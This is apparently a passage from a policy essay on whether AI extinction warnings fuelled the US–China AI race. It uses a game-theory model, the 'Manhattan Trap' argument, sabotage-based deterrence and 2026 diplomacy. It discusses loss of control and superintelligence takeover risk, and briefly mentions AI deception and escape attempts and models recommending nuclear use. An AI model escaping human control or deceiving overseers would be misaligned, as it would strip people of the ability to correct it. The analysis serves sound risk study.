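Yet the plan fits Aschenbrenner's theory poorly. He wanted the government to lock down AI laboratories as if they held nuclear secrets. The White House encouraged companies to release open models, which anyone can download and modify, hoping that American models would become the global standard. It also wanted to export American chips, models and software to any country willing to join its alliance. A government that expected AI to become a decisive weapon within a few years would have little reason to encourage companies to give their models away, so this part of the race is mostly a contest for customers and influence.

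Industry groups quickly adopted the language. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects endorsements of the plan. The AI Innovation Association said the plan would help the country win the race, and even American Beverage, which represents soft drink makers, praised its promise of American leadership in AI.

### How companies used China in lobbying

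Werner argues that between 2022 and 2024 leading AI companies shifted their message from benefits for all of humanity and the risks of their own systems towards what would happen if China took the lead. In a July 2024 article in the *Washington Post*, Altman warned that a dominant China would make foreign companies share user data and would build new cyberweapons. He asked for heavy investment in the data centres and power plants that AI needs, with the government and private companies as partners.

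According to Werner, warning about China was practically the only way to get both parties to support government spending on AI. Such warnings could also help companies avoid unwanted rules. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the United States would lose the race unless AI companies could train their models on copyrighted works. This argument had nothing to do with extinction, and a company that had never warned about losing control of AI could have made it too.

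Company leaders also cited rivalry with China to support opposite policies. In January 2025, Amodei argued for tighter controls on chips because these might leave only the United States and its allies with the most advanced models, at least for a time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the controls, saying that sales to China kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Each man's position suited his company's business, though Amodei also thinks a lead would give democracies more time to make AI safe. Werner, who criticises the companies' language, accepts that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage.

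### The defence of the national security approach

Aschenbrenner's supporters reply that he is describing governments as they are. States do compete, and a warning that ignores this may get no response from the people who can act on it. One reader who followed the debate over Futerman's essay said he was moving towards Aschenbrenner's side because he saw too much political opposition to any sensible action. He thought national security officials might be the only people able to persuade Republicans to take AI risk seriously. The emergency order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 partly supports his view.

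Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, tries to keep both accounts. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he separates a race with China for economic and military supremacy from a second race, "humanity against time", towards superintelligence. He says the United States must win the first "without triggering disaster in the second". This usefully corrects Kuiken's answer, because a victory over China would not make the technology controllable. But both races depend on the same chips, laboratories and models. A government would need to decide which of its projects belonged to which race, and the people responsible for the race with China would usually have the larger budget.

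The plan to win first and slow down later has discouraging precedents. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost all his colleagues stayed and continued the work. Around 1960, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States kept expanding its forces even after satellites had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead in AI before slowing down, but such a lead may not have been available. Beall said that DeepSeek's models matched what American models could do only months earlier.

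The defence is therefore strongest as advice on getting officials' attention. These cases give little support to Aschenbrenner's further claim that officials would use a lead to make AI safer.

### Would states have raced anyway?

We can roughly test whether the warnings caused the race by checking whether the main steps towards it came after the warnings, and whether officials referred to the warnings when explaining their decisions.

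| Date | Step towards a race | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Economic growth, national security, international competition |
| October 2022 | US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China | China's military modernisation, weapons development and surveillance |
| November 2022 to February 2023 | ChatGPT's release, and the response from Microsoft and Google | Customers and market share |
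| November 2024 | The commission's proposal for an AGI programme | Reaching AGI before China |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan | Prosperity, military strength, global standards |

The first three steps came before the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. China's leaders had seen AI as a strategic technology for years, and they aimed for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030. That target suggests ordinary industrial policy more than a search for superintelligence. Three weeks before the chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including chips. ChatGPT then gave companies a commercial reason to hurry. Google's managers declared an emergency within weeks, and in January 2023 Microsoft promised OpenAI billions of dollars.

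The later steps came after the warnings, but the official documents show little sign of their influence. The commission and the White House based their arguments on China, prosperity and military power. Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI comes closer to showing such influence, because it made American leadership and AI safety parts of a single goal. Trump came closest as a candidate, in a June 2024 podcast interview, when he called AI alarming and said that since it was going to happen, the United States had to take the lead over China. But he may have got the alarm from one set of people and the conclusion from another. Officials might also have been influenced by the warnings without citing them, which this test can't rule out.

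The two causes are hard to separate because company leaders who warn about AI and those who sell it both describe it as enormously powerful. An official who believes in AGI could have got the idea from Hinton or from an investor's presentation. The commercial explanation is also not fully independent of the warnings, because people who took the danger of AI seriously helped found both DeepMind and OpenAI. Their fears therefore contributed indirectly to the two events that did most to speed up the competition, which were the victories of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the best players of the board game Go and OpenAI's creation of ChatGPT. China's 2017 plan followed the AlphaGo victories, which many observers credit with alarming Chinese officials. Google and others were already working on technology similar to ChatGPT, so without OpenAI a successful chatbot would probably still have appeared,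 but somewhat later.

On this evidence, the public warnings since 2023 explain only a small part of the race between states. The United States and China would very probably have competed over AI without them, as they do over chips and telecommunications. The fears of 2010 to 2015 explain more, because they helped to create some of the leading companies and may have brought the commercial race forward by a year or more. The warnings could also account for much of the belief that AGI is a single threshold and that whoever crosses it first keeps everything. That belief shaped the commission's proposal but had much less influence on the chip controls or the Action Plan, which the United States government did adopt.

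## Whether US–China rivalry makes failure likely

Rivalry between the United States and China could make the warnings fail even if the warnings did not cause it. A halt that bound only one country would leave the other free to build the systems the halt was meant to prevent. Sears named three conditions that affect whether rivals restrain themselves together. As of late 2026, the evidence on all three mostly points to failure, though less strongly for China than for the United States.

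### Power, domestic interests and beliefs

The balance of power in AI is uncertain, which makes restraint risky for both sides. On 26 September President Trump claimed that the United States led China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who leads the American side of the AI talks, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in September that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump was boasting, Bessent was defending export controls, and Amodei has argued for stricter ones. Outsiders can't easily check such claims. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and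 Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so each government may form its own view of who is ahead.

Being ahead in AI can make a government willing to discuss it with a rival but not to stop developing it. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent said in May he did not think there would be discussions with China on AI if China were leading. Trump said in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". China has a different reason to be wary of stopping, because a joint halt now could keep it in second place.

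Domestic pressure in the United States also favours competition. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Sam Altman attended the White House dinner for Xi Jinping, and executives who warn of catastrophe often cite Chinese companies as a reason to keep building. Democrats offer Trump little political support for a compromise. Many want stricter rules for AI companies, but Democrats also criticised the September summit and warned against loosening limits on chip sales to China, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Officials within the administration disagree about chips too. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that these divisions are driving the latest restrictions, and that Beijing is therefore putting its hopes in Trump himself.

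Hardly anyone outside China's leadership could force it to change course. The country's latest five-year plan calls on it to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (War on the Rocks, 2026). But the leadership also sees AI as a possible danger to Communist Party rule, which gives it a reason to keep the technology under control even if it doubts the warnings about extinction.

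Trump's public statements about AI mostly follow the national account. He called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax" and later, before Xi's visit, said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". He was milder at a summit in Shenzhen in November, calling AI "almost completely good" but adding that "we have to be careful", according to VOA. Afterwards he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general.

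Xi's statements are closer to the humanity account. At the White House on 24 September he said that the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to manage AI and keep it "always under human control", and in Shenzhen he repeated the point about human control. He has little to lose by saying this, since the country in second place gains most if the leader slows down. Trump took it that way, telling reporters that "they want to stop our progress". The suspicion now comes from the leading country, whereas in 1946 the leading country proposed joint control and the other suspected a trick.

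### A game with two states

A simple game shows how these beliefs interact. Suppose each government must choose whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented, and higher ones are better.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3 for each | US −2, China 5 |
| US races | US 5, China −2 | 1 for each |

If either country races, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe. Both countries then score −20 instead of the scores in the table, no matter which one caused it.

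If China holds back, restraint is worth 3 to the United States and racing is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 5 − 25*p*, so racing is better whenever *p* is below 0.08. If China races, racing is worth 1 − 21*p* to the United States and restraint is worth −2 − 18*p*. Racing is then better unless catastrophe is certain, because a country that holds back alone faces the same risk of catastrophe and also loses the contest.

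Below 8%, therefore, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both race, although both would have been better off if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Above 8%, each country prefers mutual restraint even to winning alone, but it will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Both racing and both holding back are then equilibria, outcomes that neither country can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

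How confident it must be depends on *p*. At *p* = 0.2, racing is worth 0 if the rival restrains and −3.2 if the rival races, while restraint is worth 3 or −5.6. If *q* is the probability that the rival restrains, holding back is the better choice when

3*q* − 5.6(1 − *q*) ≥ −3.2(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be at least 0.44. For any *p* of 0.08 or more, the required confidence is (3 − 3*p*) ÷ (1 + 22*p*).

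| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Confidence needed that the rival will restrain |
|---|---|
| 5% | None is enough |
| 8% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

Senator John Kennedy thought even a 1% risk was serious enough to act on, but in this game, two governments that believed in a 1% risk would both race. A safety researcher at Anthropic gave a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade, according to ABC News. A president who took 10% as the risk of racing would still need to be 84% sure that China would not race before deciding not to race either.

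### Why different beliefs block agreement

Suppose that China's leaders put the risk at 20% and America's leaders put it at 5%. The United States races regardless of what China does. China's leaders can see this, so they race too, although they would much prefer that neither country did. The less worried government decides the outcome for both, so those giving the warning gain little by persuading only one of them.

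Two governments that both fear catastrophe can also fail to hold back. If each puts the risk at 20% but sees an even chance that the other puts it below 8% and so will race, its confidence that the other will hold back can't exceed 50%. It needs 44% to hold back itself, so it must be almost sure that a rival who shares its fear will act on it. Talking doesn't easily solve this, because a government secretly planning to race would also call the danger grave to get its rival to hold back. Xi's remarks about human control are consistent both with fear and with only wanting the Americans to slow down. Evidence that scientists in both countries could check would help more, as would restraint that visibly put a government at a disadvantage.

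Whether governments race depends as much on the size of the prize as on the risk. If winning alone is worth 10 instead of 5, racing remains the dominant strategy until *p* reaches about 23%, so two governments that both believed the risk was 20% would still race. A warning that convinces a leader only that AI will be powerful makes him more likely to race, because it raises his estimate of the prize but not of *p*.

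Real governments can race at different speeds. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which usually helps them cooperate because a country that cheats this year can expect punishment next year. But a government that believes whoever wins first will take everything doesn't expect anyone to be able to punish it afterward. Trump's slogan, taken literally, describes that kind of contest.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

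*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence while granting two assumptions that its supporters need. One is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper draws three consequences from these assumptions.

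The first is war. If an American project could make China's nuclear weapons useless, China's leaders would see it as a threat to their country's existence. They might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, gambling that a limited strike would not provoke full nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but that contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or the rivals might think they could win the race, in which case the United States might lose it.

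The next danger is loss of control, because a system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. The system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too quickly for other states to keep up, and people would find it hardest to stay in control during such fast growth. Even if the United States won and kept its system under control, whoever ran the system would have enough power to override courts and elections, which might end the American democracy that winning was supposed to protect.

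Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", which corresponds to the game when *p* is above 8%. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that danger alone. *p* can be the chance of any disaster that racing brings on both countries, including war, so a leader who doubts that AI will escape human control could still have reason to put *p* above 8%.

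Supporters of competition can drop the first assumption and expect AI to bring steady economic and military gains with no sudden victory. The argument does not apply to that kind of race, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most American policy makers in 2024 wanted a general technological lead rather than a rush to superintelligence. They think a government can pursue one without the other. That may be true of governments, but several of the companies that give the United States its lead say they want to build superintelligence.

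Showing that a race is bad for everyone also doesn't show that states will avoid it. In the game, both countries racing remains an equilibrium at every *p* below 1. Two leaders who fully accepted the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* could still race if each doubted that the other accepted it.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also warn of war and loss of control, and add the risk that the United States starts a race and loses it. They describe how war might start without a superweapon. Two governments could judge the balance of power differently and both expect to win, or one could enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had disabled its defences. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that leaders who mistakenly feared a first strike could still be quick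 to fire in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", so the United States could create the competitor it wants to beat by rushing ahead. Critics can point to China's five-year plan, though leading in technology generally is a different aim from building superintelligence. They can also point out that a government with China's resources could change its mind quickly. But some of what Rendall and colleagues recommend would make sense even if they are wrong about China. They want the United States to improve AI safety on its own as well as with others, and research that makes American AI systems easier to control is useful whatever China does.

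### Deterrence by sabotage

Even if states don't trust each other, fear might restrain them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, propose a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by hacking a training run to corrupt it and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Every government would expect this, so none would try. The three think the great powers are already in roughly this position, and they want governments to make it more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities.

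In the game, a credible threat of sabotage makes racing alone less valuable. If the threat lowers the prize from 5 to 3, then at any risk of catastrophe above zero, a country that expects its rival to show restraint does better by doing the same. The proposal could therefore influence leaders who think the danger of extinction is tiny, which none of the scientists' warnings can do, and it needs no treaty.

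But the threat works only if a government can tell when its rival has gone too far. AI improves gradually, and the same data centre may both serve customers and train a dangerous system. A state might wait for certainty and strike too late, or act on suspicion and start a war over an ordinary product. Sabotage might also fail, since a company can keep copies of a model in several places. Katzke and Futerman treat this kind of attack as a main reason to avoid a race.

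Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone calls it a strategy, so it is safer to discuss the limits openly. Vague limits can also deter, as they often did in the Cold War. This is a good argument for talks between the two militaries. It is less convincing as an argument for deterrence instead of an agreement, because this kind of deterrence requires intelligence about the rival's laboratories nearly as good as a treaty would. Deterrence also adds the danger that engineers whose training run failed by accident might conclude that the enemy had attacked them.

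### Whether either side could check

Many sceptics think a joint halt would fail at this point. Besides the difficulty of detecting cheating, War on the Rocks points to states' reluctance to reveal their capabilities. An inspector with enough access to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model might also be able to copy the permitted ones. Even a government that knew where every advanced chip was would not know who was using it. Chinese organisations can rent computing power in foreign data centres, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to restrict such rentals too.

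Katzke and Futerman reply that arms control has usually worked when inspectors could distinguish the military activity from civilian ones and when the activity was not integrated into the economy. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions. A secret government programme at a remote site probably would, but it is much less obvious that this holds for a company that describes its next and most powerful model as a product and trains it in the data centres that serve its customers.

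A better reply is that checks don't have to be perfect, though how good they must be depends on how likely leaders think catastrophe is. If a government puts the risk at 50%, it needs to be only 12.5% confident that its rival won't race, so even crude monitoring through satellite images, electricity use and chip sales would be enough. At 5%, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, so confidence alone wouldn't stop it.

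Fast detection could still help at 5%. If each side could detect the other's cheating and catch up before the cheater gained anything, neither could race alone. That would leave only mutual restraint, worth 3 to each country, and a mutual race, worth at most 1. Restraint would then be better even for two governments that did not believe in the catastrophe. The superpowers agreed to limit their missiles for much the same reason.

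For AI, the time it takes to detect cheating therefore matters as much as the chance of detecting it. Inspectors would have to notice within weeks if a few months' head start would be decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, but would have much longer if a lead brings only gradual gains. If Trump's estimate of the American lead is right, China is a year or more behind and couldn't quickly catch up after discovering that the United States had cheated. China would need more than good intelligence before it could safely rely on such an agreement, and the United States has shown no wish to provide anything more. Trump said in September, "I'm not looking to open it up."

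### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have reached three understandings on AI since 2024. None of them limits how capable a system either country may build.

| Date | What they agreed | How it was made public |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Official statements |
| September 2026 | A dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents | Separate written accounts |
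| November 2026 | Humans should take part in major military decisions that involve AI | Bessent's remarks to a television interviewer |

President Biden and Xi reached the understanding on nuclear weapons in Lima. Their officials had discussed AI in Geneva six months earlier, but no second round followed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks, as Vincent Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The former American officials quoted there defended the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a national securitization argument. The trade board that Trump and Xi also agreed on in May seems to exclude AI and advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

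Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, held the first session of the new dialogue during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi then endorsed it in Washington. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises another exchange "by November 2026". China's foreign ministry still calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence and says the next round will be in November, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*.

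Both accounts mention the risks and benefits of AI and the channel for incidents. The Chinese account, as War on the Rocks quotes it, also says that the two countries can jointly prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI" and that "AI must be kept under human control". The American passage on the dialogue has no equivalent commitment.

The agreement implied little, and Trump soon weakened it further. Two days after the summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Lianhe Zaobao reported that on 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese companies could. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) had already contrasted the private talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails.

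The proposed agenda for the next round was more ambitious than anything Trump had said. In October 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account run by the Chinese state broadcaster, suggested that the two sides define what counts as a major risk and which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control. It also proposed that they agree on which incidents a government must report, how soon, and what should happen if it doesn't. Bessent also mentioned uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject, as well as the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Both sides therefore listed loss of control, but they treated it as an emergency to report rather than a reason to build less AI.

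Bessent set out the American position in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that nobody should have illusions about how much the two countries differed.

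Six days later the Commerce Department issued its new chip rules, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent safety risks from AI, and the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for US–China relations as a whole, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

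The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans "always" involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA found no mention of this understanding in the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese account of the meeting, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), mentions human control of AI but not military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same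 interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said that American laboratories had to stay ahead.

The governments confirmed 27 November for the next dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Meeting that day would keep the promise made in September, which was only to meet. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published on 24 November 2026, argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that could become the first shared rule about what companies build.

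### The talks as confidence-building

The warning clearly passes Sears's first test, because scientists and company leaders have put it to both governments many times. The second test is whether the great powers accepted the warning. The talks go further than the recent AI summits did, because both governments now discuss AI systems that escape human control. But Trump and Bessent have put the rivalry first, and Xi has not offered to slow Chinese development, so the warning still fails this test. The third test is whether states took sufficient measures. The military understanding could prevent an accidental war if the armed forces on both sides follow it, but it doesn't affect what happens inside a company's data centre.

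War on the Rocks instead suggests judging the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals avoid misunderstanding each other. By that standard they are worth having. Some language models, including one from China's DeepSeek, have readily recommended using nuclear weapons in simulated crises. War on the Rocks also says that a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. Neither government gains from such an accident, however much it wants to win the race.

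Rivals have often agreed on measures like these. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, and American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two navies agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea. In 1987 the governments opened centres for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks, and President Obama used the same system in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The American and Chinese militaries already have similar rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Their officers reviewed these rules in Shanghai in the same week that Trump met Xi, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

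These precedents show that rivals can agree on measures that leave their military strength intact. A hotline left both arsenals untouched, and the rules at sea did not stop either navy from building ships. A government can also abandon such measures easily, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. War on the Rocks warns that the negotiations can become an end in themselves, with diplomats judging success by the number of meetings instead of the dangers avoided.

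When the superpowers limited their nuclear forces in 1972, they had rough parity and satellites to check compliance. The United States and China have neither parity nor a tested way to check compliance on AI, or at least American leaders think they are ahead. Both governments also regard the technology as a source of national power. In the game, a leader who puts the risk below 8% will race whatever Xi says, and Trump has doubted the danger publicly enough for Xi to know that he may be such a leader.

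The rivalry therefore makes a joint limit on the most capable systems unlikely for now. But much of the obstacle is what leaders believe about the risks and about the gains from winning, and those beliefs can change. Better ways to detect cheating could also make an agreement possible before those beliefs do. The Cold War is only modestly encouraging about how long this might take. Nine years passed between the hotline and the first agreement to limit long-range missiles, and the superpowers' combined nuclear arsenal grew by thousands of weapons in that time.

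## Fast progress, late evidence and lock-in

By 1972, when the superpowers first limited their missiles, both had built their defences around nuclear weapons and neither was ready to give them up. Abolition would have been far easier in 1946, when only one country had the bomb and it had only a handful, but governments then had less evidence of the danger.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily control a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. In a passage quoted in *A theory of international technology regulation*, he added that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Control becomes costly because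 of lock-in, which means that a technology is so built into economies and defence that leaders won't accept the losses from removing it. Walker (2020), writing about nuclear weapons, lists related terms, including entrapment, entrenchment and path dependence.

Rules can also become locked in. Before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments had a few treaties on matters such as liability, but their safety standards for reactors were not binding. Within a year they adopted two conventions on warning other countries of an accident and helping them afterwards, but neither did anything to prevent accidents. A 1994 convention made existing technical standards binding but included only weak provisions for checking compliance. *A theory of international technology regulation* attributes this to the industry already being entrenched and to negotiators building on the rules they had. Governments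 that guard their sovereignty might have refused inspections anyway, so the case doesn't prove that lock-in was decisive. But it is a reason to look closely at the voluntary promises AI companies made in Seoul, since later laws may make them binding without making them much stricter.

Acting early is not enough either. Synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, has no entrenched industry yet, but uncertainty and a few countries' lead in the field have kept its international rules mostly non-binding.

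### Rendall's argument from the bomb

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, Rendall applies the dilemma to nuclear weapons. People disagreed about the threat in the 1940s, and by the time it was widely recognised, states had organised their defence and alliances around the weapons.

The other half of his argument explains why later generations kept nuclear weapons. Many people believe that these weapons make major wars rarer, but would make a war far worse if one came. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded" good, meaning that people enjoy its benefits now and may leave the harm to others, including future generations, other countries and other species. Each generation can therefore find that deterrence serves its own interests until it fails. Rendall thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred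 than one in a million. If it stays near one in a hundred, war becomes almost certain in the long run.

He doesn't claim that people consciously gamble with their descendants' lives. In two surveys from 2018, Americans put their lifetime chance of being affected by a nuclear attack at close to 50%. But most Americans probably still see the danger as distant, as people did in the Cold War surveys, so their leaders can put the problem off. Years without a disaster also make people complacent. After many successful flights, NASA officials worried less about small flaws in the space shuttle's design, until *Challenger* broke up in 1986.

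Rendall argues in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* that if deterrence does prevent wars, it gives the living "a better chance of dying in bed" at the expense of those who must live with the aftermath when it fails. A defender could answer that future generations also benefit when deterrence prevents wars. That answer works only if somebody ends the risk before deterrence fails, and Rendall sees little sign of governments trying. He says they could disarm under a world government able to enforce the agreement, but they value their sovereignty more.

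Rendall hesitates to extend the argument to AI because of Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, such as living with nuclear arsenals, while a transition risk ends once the transition is complete. Many people consider superintelligence a transition risk because they think the danger will pass once researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Rendall doubts that it will be so simple. He says alignment may be a long and untidy process, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and a solution might not last.

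### Why each step can look worth taking

Suppose every major step in AI capability carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A leader in office for four steps faces a chance of about 4%. Over fifty steps, or about a dozen such leaders, the chance rises to about 39%.

Suppose also that a successful step is worth 2 to the leader, in growth or military strength, and that a catastrophe is worth −100. On average he gains 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100, or 0.98, so he takes the step. His successor gets the same answer, because risks that people have already survived are not part of the calculation.

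Even though the small risks add up, taking all fifty steps could still be a reasonable gamble if the total loss from a catastrophe were 100. It becomes a bad gamble when the leader ignores what others would lose. If the loss to everyone, including later generations, is 1,000, a step makes sense only if it is worth more than about 10 to the world, but the leader takes it for a gain of 2.

The risk may also be very uneven. Rendall borrows an image of AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a halt. Each rung brings the companies five times as much money, but the top one kills everybody, and nobody knows where it is. If the fatal rung is equally likely to be any one of a hundred, the first step carries a 1% risk. After fifty safe steps, the next one carries a 2% risk, because only fifty rungs remain. The climbers would then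 be in more danger than at the start but, like the NASA officials, probably more confident.

The table compares these possibilities with one in which researchers solve alignment after ten steps and the danger ends.

| Steps taken | Total risk at 1% per step | Total risk if alignment ends the danger after ten steps | Total risk if one step in 100 is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
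| 20 | 18% | 10% | 20% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% | 50% |

If solving alignment can end the danger, the total risk depends on how many steps companies take before researchers solve it. A pause would then help a great deal if researchers could do the work on existing models, but much less if they needed more capable systems to study. If they have to align each new generation of models afresh, as Rendall suspects they might, the total risk keeps rising, as it does for nuclear war.

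### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, tested three years later. That is about eight doublings, or one every four to five months.

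The comparison is rough. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the results for some recent models by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A model that fails half the time is also a poor substitute for a person in many jobs. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, has risen quickly but steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, according to a September 2026 update. None of these figures measures how likely people are to lose control, so a doubling on METR's scale is not a "step" in the sense of the example.

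Diplomacy has usually been much slower. The ozone agreement took 13 years and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took 23, though negotiations on biological weapons took only four. Over four years, a doubling every four months would multiply the length of tasks AI can complete by 4,096, turning 16 hours into more than 30 years of full-time work. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could end the trend well before then, but even much slower growth would change what negotiators had to regulate while they were still negotiating.

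The warnings about AI have lasted twelve years if counted from 2014, as Sears did, or three if counted from the public letters of 2023.

### Whether speed helps or hurts

Fast progress could make leaders less tempted to leave the danger to somebody else. If twenty steps, each with a 1% risk, came during one leader's time in office, he would face an 18% risk himself. The total risk would pass the 8% threshold in the game between the United States and China at the ninth step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) suggests that, if the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. Trump will still be president that year.

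This helps only if leaders add up the risk from each step. A president who decides about one model at a time sees a 1% risk each time, however quickly the decisions come. Faster progress may also make the prize look bigger, and in the game a bigger prize led a country to accept more risk before it stopped racing.

Fast progress also makes evidence go out of date quickly. Researchers can now study deception and escape attempts in working systems, whereas in 2014 Bostrom mostly had to reason about imaginary ones. But by the time the trial of novices in a biology laboratory appeared in 2026, companies had released better models than the ones it tested. Tests also become too easy. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected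 set fourteen months later. A treaty that defined dangerous systems by their scores on such a test might be obsolete before any country ratified it.

Talks between Washington and Beijing are moving more slowly than that. Their second session is set for about six months after the agreement to restart them. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would almost triple in that time.

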